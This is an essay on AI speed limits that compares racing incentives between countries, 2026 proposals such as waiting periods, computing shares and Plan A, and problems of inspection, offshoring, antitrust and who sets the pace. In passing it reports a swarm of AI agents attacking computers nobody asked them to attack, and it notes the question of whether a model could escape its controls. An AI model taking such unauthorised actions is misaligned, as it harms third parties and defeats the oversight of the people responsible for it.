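Suppose two countries each decide whether to race or slow down. If both slow, each gets a result of zero. A country that races alone gains 2 from being ahead, and one that slows alone loses 6 from being at its rival's mercy. Racing also does some harm at home. The table compares each country's result from its best choice with that from the other choice.

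| Harm at home from racing | If the rival slows | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Race (1 instead of 0) | Race (−1 instead of −6) |
| 4 | Slow (0 instead of −2) | Race (−4 instead of −6) |
| 8 | Slow (0 instead of −6) | Slow (−6 instead of −8) |

The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when the harm is 1 and a stag hunt when it is 4. When it is 8, each should slow down whatever the other does, so neither needs a treaty.

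Governments may not see it that way, because under extremal Goodhart the usual measures miss the harm. Two governments that looked only at output could mistake a harm of 8 for a harm of 1. Both would race, each believing its rival had left it no choice, and both would end up at −8. Revalidation could stop this race without negotiation, since a government that learned the true figure would want to slow down for its own country's sake.

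It would want to only if it cared about the people being harmed. A ruler who gains power from higher output and loses nothing when wages fall may treat the harm as 1 even if he knows it is 8. Firms in each country also bear only a small part of the harm they do. A national limit can solve that problem, since a government can enforce the same rule on every firm.

Some of the harm also crosses borders. If a country protects its bookkeepers at home, they may still lose their jobs to cheap AI services from abroad, unless it limits those services too.

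The loss from falling behind a rival matters as much as the harm at home, and a country can reduce that loss. It could limit AI in offices and schools but not in military research, and spend a larger share of its smaller economy on defense. Suppose the two economies start at the same size and the rival spends 3% of its output on defense. After ten years, a country that has grown by 3% a year would have to spend 4% to match a rival that has grown by 6% a year, which most rich countries could afford. If the rival had grown by 20% a year, the country would have to spend 14%, about the share the United States spent at the height of the Korean War.

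## What speed limits on AI were proposed in 2026, and who could enforce them?

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing here means moderating how fast companies develop more capable AI. The signers did not ask for a particular speed.

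A week later, in *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested four ways the US government could limit the speed of AI development on its own. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, and mainly want to reduce the risk of human extinction.

The simplest proposal is a temporary pause, during which the government would forbid companies to make their best models more capable. For example, it could require them to use all their computing power to run finished models for customers.

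A looser rule would set minimum shares of computing, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, so they would only check that the company published all the code and results from that 25%. Few companies would use that share for their most valuable research, because rivals could read it. If both figures are shares of all the company's computing, it could use at most 5% for private research.

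The government could also require companies to wait, perhaps at least nine months, after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. This would slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better one.

Lifland and colleagues think the ideal rule would cap the risk itself, and they call the other limits imperfect proxies for it. Outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company's work, which might be capped at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month. A company with safer methods could move faster. But the estimates would be subjective, so an incompetent or malicious government could misuse this rule more easily than the others. A 1% monthly risk is also much too high for anything but a short emergency, since it compounds to about 11% over a year and 70% over ten years.

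The pause and the computing shares would slow AI research but could speed up economic change. A company that has to devote most of its chips to customers would probably cut its prices to attract enough of them, and other firms would then automate more work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, would welcome that. He told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) in a podcast interview that AI companies should automate other people's jobs first and their own last. That order makes sense if the main danger is a sudden jump in AI capability, but it makes things worse if the danger is that output stops tracking welfare.

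### Anthropic's proposals and its own limits

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had started to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used the time for safety research. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, coordinating standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and then seeking agreement with governments such as China's.

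On November 30, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would make companies do much of this. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Parekh (2026) summarizes the parts that would affect speed in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the government could block the training or release of a model whose safety and security had not kept up with its capability. According to Parekh, Amodei had also considered limiting computing for research but now prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. These thresholds resemble Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, in which the cap rises with the evidence.

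Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends and presents the difference as a sign of investor pressure on AI companies.

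A wait costs a company less time than its length suggests, because researchers keep working with the old model. Suppose the new model would make research *k* times as fast as the old one does, and the next project lasts longer than the wait, *d*. The project then finishes late by

*d*(1 − 1/*k*).

| Length of the wait | Delay if the new model makes research 20% faster | Delay if it makes research twice as fast |
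|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic) | 2 days | 7 days |
| 60–90 days (Amodei's proposed law) | 10–15 days | 30–45 days |
| 9 months (Lifland and colleagues) | 1.5 months | 4.5 months |

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help as they would without it. A single new model probably adds much less to that speed, so the 14-day wait may delay Anthropic by only two or three days per model. Amodei replies that even a short wait stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen it. The wait also slows research more when a new model would speed it up more, so nobody has to notice the acceleration and tighten the limit.

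Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei puts the American lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so six weeks would use up between 12% and 23% of it. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

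OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that companies would need safeguards before each increase in capability. This distance limit moves as people check the results, which is a sound design. But Parekh points out that OpenAI specifies no waiting period, government role or means of enforcement.

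### Plan A and an economy that doubles every year

The most ambitious proposal is *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario that describes, year by year, what the AI Futures Project thinks governments should do. Under this plan, called Plan A, the United States and China stop training new models for a while, then resume under a shared ceiling on capability, which they raise together. Companies have to publish their research. In the mid-2030s both countries stop raising the ceiling at about the level of the best human experts. They build superintelligence only in 2040, ten years later than they would have without the agreement.

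Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) mentions "double-digit and even triple-digit" yearly economic growth under the plan. Rodriguez and Cox give about 85% by 2032–33, with a cap of one doubling a year. They also write of "economic growth roughly doubling every year". The cap makes clear that this means the economy doubles, not that its growth rate rises from 5% to 10% and then 20%. A footnote in the plan says that world output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of about 70% a year. This is within the cap, which would allow output to grow 1,024-fold over ten years.

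Growth of 85% a year is far above the 3.7% limit in the earlier example, where each check took five years. Plan A is therefore hardly cautious about economic measures, though it is very cautious about superintelligence. Under Plan A, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, so every measure that statisticians tested in an economy of wage earners would be far outside its validated range.

Even the size of the economy would become hard to measure. In the scenario, the government gives everyone a "citizen's dividend" that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. The dividend grows 64-fold in two years, while a cap of one doubling a year lets output grow only fourfold. This may be because the dividend starts as a small share of output, or because the two figures adjust for prices differently. The method of adjustment matters for any cap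 on growth. If the price of a legal contract falls from $1,000 to $10 and people draw up a hundred times as many, spending on contracts stays the same, but output measured at the old prices rises a hundredfold.

Unlike the American proposals, Plan A directly limits economic change. *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* says governments would restrict how fast firms can deploy new computing and robots, and auction deployment permits to fund the dividend. Astral Codex Ten adds that countries would confine AI-driven growth to special zones that all of them could monitor. The purpose is to prevent an arms race. If the American and Chinese economies started out equal and grew by 150% and 100% a year, the American economy would be about nine times the size of China's after ten years. The cap wasn't based on how quickly people could revalidate their measures, but a government that wanted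 slower growth could use the same system and auction fewer permits.

The plan also aims to be reversible. Each country would build its new data centers where its rival could easily threaten them. *Executive summary*, a reader's guide to the plan, gives the example of Chinese data centers in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. If the agreement collapsed, both sides would destroy the new computers, so neither could use them to race ahead. That might work in the first few years, but once machines did most of the paid work, destroying the computers would wreck both economies, and neither government could easily convince the other that it would go through with it.

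| Proposal | What it would slow | Limit | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues' computing shares | Private AI research | At least 70% of computing for customers and 25% for published safety work | Outside auditors |
| Lifland and colleagues' age limit | AI research done by AI | Models at least 9 months old | The US government |
| Amodei's proposed law | AI research done by AI, and unsafe models | 60–90 days, plus capability thresholds | A government agency |
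| Anthropic's own rule | AI research done by AI | 14 days | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's proposal | Capability relative to people | No figure | Nobody named |
| Plan A | AI development and economic growth | A shared capability ceiling, and one doubling of the economy a year | The US and China, inspecting each other |

### Limits on automation itself

Governments have shown much less interest in slowing what firms do with AI. Amodei's proposals on job losses, such as wage insurance, would soften the change and perhaps slow it a little, but they set no limit on its speed.

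The European Parliament rejected a tax on robots in 2017. That year, South Korea's government decided to reduce a tax break for firms that invest in automation. Newspapers called this the world's first robot tax, although it was a cut to a subsidy. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a robot tax in the United States in October 2025, but Congress has not adopted one. Lehr and Restrepo's work suggests that a sensible tax might start at around 10% and fall as displaced workers find other jobs.

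Limits on single industries are more common, though few are gradual. Illinois banned AI systems from providing therapy in August 2025. California's governor vetoed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have kept human drivers in heavy driverless trucks. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts have a contract that bans fully automated terminals until September 2030, which they can enforce by striking. None of these limits loosens in steps as evidence arrives. This family of defenses would call for limits such as a yearly cap on the share of an industry's work that firms may hand to AI, but no such cap seems to exist anywhere.

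Many more people want to limit data centers, usually because of electricity bills, water or noise. In December 2025, Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centers, and some American towns and counties have imposed temporary moratoriums. Parekh reports that candidates for governor who promised tougher rules won in states including Texas, Ohio and Georgia in the November 2026 elections. They take office in January, so how strict their rules will be is still unknown. The White House, however, supports building more data centers, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

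A data-center moratorium is a poor way to slow automation locally, because an insurer in Ohio can replace its clerks with software that runs in Virginia. A national moratorium would have more effect, because it would make computing scarcer and more expensive across the country. But if engineers got three times as much work out of each chip, firms could automate three times as much without new data centers.

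*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a cap on the computing that companies use to run AI, with tradable permits. The cap is meant to cut emissions and reward efficiency, and it may do that well. It would have the same weakness if it were used to limit economic change, because a company that halved the computing it needed for each task could automate twice as many tasks under the same cap.

### What an inspector would have to see

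Computing is the easiest thing to inspect because only a few companies design advanced AI chips and few factories make them. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the computing relevant to AI is in large data centers that countries could declare, and that monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new one. Astral Codex Ten gives the plan's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, but equipment to show what those chips are doing would take one or two years to develop.

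The missing 1.5% limits how long an agreement can safely last. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country using its hidden chips would need more than ten years to build a dangerous lead, so a slowdown that lasted longer would become steadily less safe. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, governments might also have to cap production of consumer hardware, or require it to use chips that can't train AI, if production were heading for about twice its present level.

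A waiting period is harder to check than a number of chips. Someone inside the company would have to find out when a model finished training and what each team uses it for. The same model may help one engineer with a security flaw and another with a training method, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that auditors would need a way to recognize when a company was using AI to do AI research.

This is the purpose of Amodei's embedded evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to host them, and Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have influence only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator who earns a fifth as much for similar work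 will eventually apply for one. He expects the arrangement to resemble the one between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved the energy company's accounts until the company collapsed.

Amodei's November proposal would address part of this by letting government agencies, or testers they license, block a training run. The rest would need separate rules, under which the government could pay evaluators from a levy on all AI companies and bar them for several years from working for any company they had inspected. Regulators would also have to use their legal powers in time. The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 failure found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Fed supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them quickly enough.

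Most inspection is voluntary for now. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies agreed with the White House in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering making the accord binding. That would give inspectors some power, but it would not set a speed limit, because the companies agreed to press ahead.

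A limit on automation would require inspectors to watch millions of employers rather than a handful of laboratories. Employers' own reports are unlikely to be enough. Since March 2025, New York has asked firms that announce large layoffs whether automation was a reason, and hardly any said yes in the first year. If a firm could save $100,000 by exceeding its limit on automated bookkeeping, and inspectors caught one offender in twenty, the fine would have to exceed $2 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. A fine that large would bankrupt many small firms.

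Tax authorities solve a similar problem by having banks report the interest they pay, which leaves savers little chance of hiding it. AI suppliers could likewise report how much each business customer buys and for what kind of work. An inspector could then visit only firms whose purchases didn't match their declared use. This would miss firms that run an open model on their own machines, but most small firms would probably find it easier to comply than to do that.

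### Work that moves elsewhere

A limit in one place encourages firms to move. When Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022, developers built many of them just across the border, in the Malaysian state of Johor.

Companies can't move AI research so easily, because it depends on scarce chips and a few thousand specialists. Lifland and colleagues also argue that slowing American research would slow China's, since Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and fewer secrets to steal. That is plausible for a delay of some months, but in a longer one Chinese developers would catch up and have to rely on their own research, which is already good. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, concludes in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* that domestic rules are the most promising kind of collective restraint,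 but that their effect is limited if other countries are less careful.

Office work is easier to move abroad than data centers or laboratories. Suppose a clerk processes an invoice for $2 and software does it for 50 cents. If a country caps automated bookkeeping and lets firms trade permits, a permit could cost up to $1.50 per invoice, because that is what the software saves. A supplier in a country without a cap might charge 60 cents. Firms would send their invoices there, and the first country would lose both the clerks' jobs and the software business.

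The European Union faces this problem with carbon emissions. Since January 2026, importers of steel, cement and a few other products have owed a charge on the carbon emitted in making them, so a factory gains little by moving to a country without a carbon price. A similar charge of $1.50 on each invoice processed abroad would raise the foreign supplier's price to $2.10, and companies would no longer save money by sending the work there.

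The charge would be difficult to collect because a processed invoice arrives as a file, and nobody can tell by looking at it whether a person or a program did the work. When importers lack data on their steel's emissions, the EU assumes a standard figure. A government could likewise assume that software did the work unless the supplier showed payroll records, though this would burden honest accounting firms in countries like India and the Philippines. Many trade agreements also forbid customs duties on electronic transmissions. Taxing domestic buyers on all automated bookkeeping, whoever supplies it, would be simpler. Neither the tax nor the charge would help firms that compete in foreign markets, because their rivals there would not pay either one.

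A border charge works best for services that customers buy separately, such as bookkeeping. It would work badly for a foreign car whose maker had used AI to replace its designers, accountants and sales staff, because each of those jobs would make up only a small and unknown part of the car's price.

### Agreements between rivals

American antitrust law makes it risky for companies to slow down together. It forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back a product, because customers then wait longer or pay more. In September, the Associated Press reported, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business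 group, asked antitrust experts about this in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to issue guidance.

They have some reason to be wary. In 1969 the US government accused the large carmakers of using a joint research program to delay pollution controls. The companies had presented the program as cooperation in the public interest, and they settled the case without a trial. A broad waiver for AI companies could give similar cover to an agreement to keep prices high.

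A law would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies that all wait 60 days to comply with a statute have not made an agreement with each other. A company may also decide on its own to slow down, as Anthropic did. Antitrust law is therefore mainly an obstacle to voluntary agreements across the industry to slow down, which is a good reason to prefer legislation.

No such law covers China. At a summit in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments took a first step by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and announcing a dialogue on AI. After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Catherine Thorbecke reported that President Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said AI should stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that people must always take part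 in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement. None of these steps limits how fast AI can advance, but the hotline may still help later, because governments that have already exchanged accident reports would find it easier to exchange reports of training runs.

*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* makes the best case against expecting much more. Inspections can show whether each side is keeping an agreement, but they can't make both sides want one. Plan A offers China access to American methods and time to catch up, which are the terms Washington is least likely to accept. If the United States insisted on keeping its lead, China would see the agreement as a way to hold it back. The AI Futures Project itself puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%, and Semafor compares the plan's politics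 to a fairy tale. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

### Who should set the pace?

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Altman and Elon Musk did endorse his September essay within hours. Some critics see self-interest in the proposals. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but argues that everything he proposes would benefit Anthropic, which was then leading the race and preparing to go public. Anthropic already does much of the testing he wants the government to require of everyone, so a law would cost its rivals more. Scientific American reported similar suspicions about an earlier call for a pause, which came days after Anthropic confidentially filed for its stock market listing.

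The delays Anthropic imposed on itself in November are some evidence against this view, since a company that only wanted to burden its rivals would not have moved more than 100 of its own staff away from improving its models. The evidence is not strong, because Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delays, so investors apparently didn't expect them to be very expensive. In any case, a proposal can benefit the person who makes it and still be right, and the sensible response to the conflict of interest is to let someone else set the numbers in the proposal.

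In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, see the AI race as a stag hunt, in which each company and country needs to be sure that the others will slow down too (Landemore and Tang, 2026). Evaluators can report what a company is doing, but if the company hired them and wrote the standards they apply, rival companies have little reason to believe them, and rival governments have even less. Landemore and Tang therefore want a citizens' assembly that represents people from around the world and is independent of both AI companies and national governments.

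Members of an assembly of this kind would have no shares in Anthropic and no election to win. They could decide how much growth to give up for safety, or how far household incomes may fall behind output before firms have to stop automating. Experts can't settle those questions from data alone. The members would be much less able to judge whether a model could escape its controls, and would have to rely on specialists, many of whom have worked for the AI companies.

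An assembly also can't enforce anything. Ireland's citizens' assembly recommended legalizing abortion in 2017, and it succeeded because the government then held a referendum. In France, 150 citizens drew up 149 proposals on climate policy in 2020, and the government weakened or dropped many of them. A global assembly would have no government behind it, and members from China might not feel free to disagree with their government. Starting within one country would be more realistic, with a legislature that had promised in advance to vote on the assembly's figures.

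Enforcing those figures would still require an agency with the power to stop a training run or fine an employer. Carlsmith warns that restraint can concentrate power dangerously, especially when it is international. A government that can decide which companies may build advanced AI could favor its friends or keep the best systems for itself. Amodei wants the agency to follow a defined process so that it can't make arbitrary decisions in secret. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. Publishing each decision with its evidence, and letting companies and citizens challenge it in court, would reduce the danger further. These safeguards would also slow the agency down, so the law should let it order a short halt immediately and justify the order afterward.
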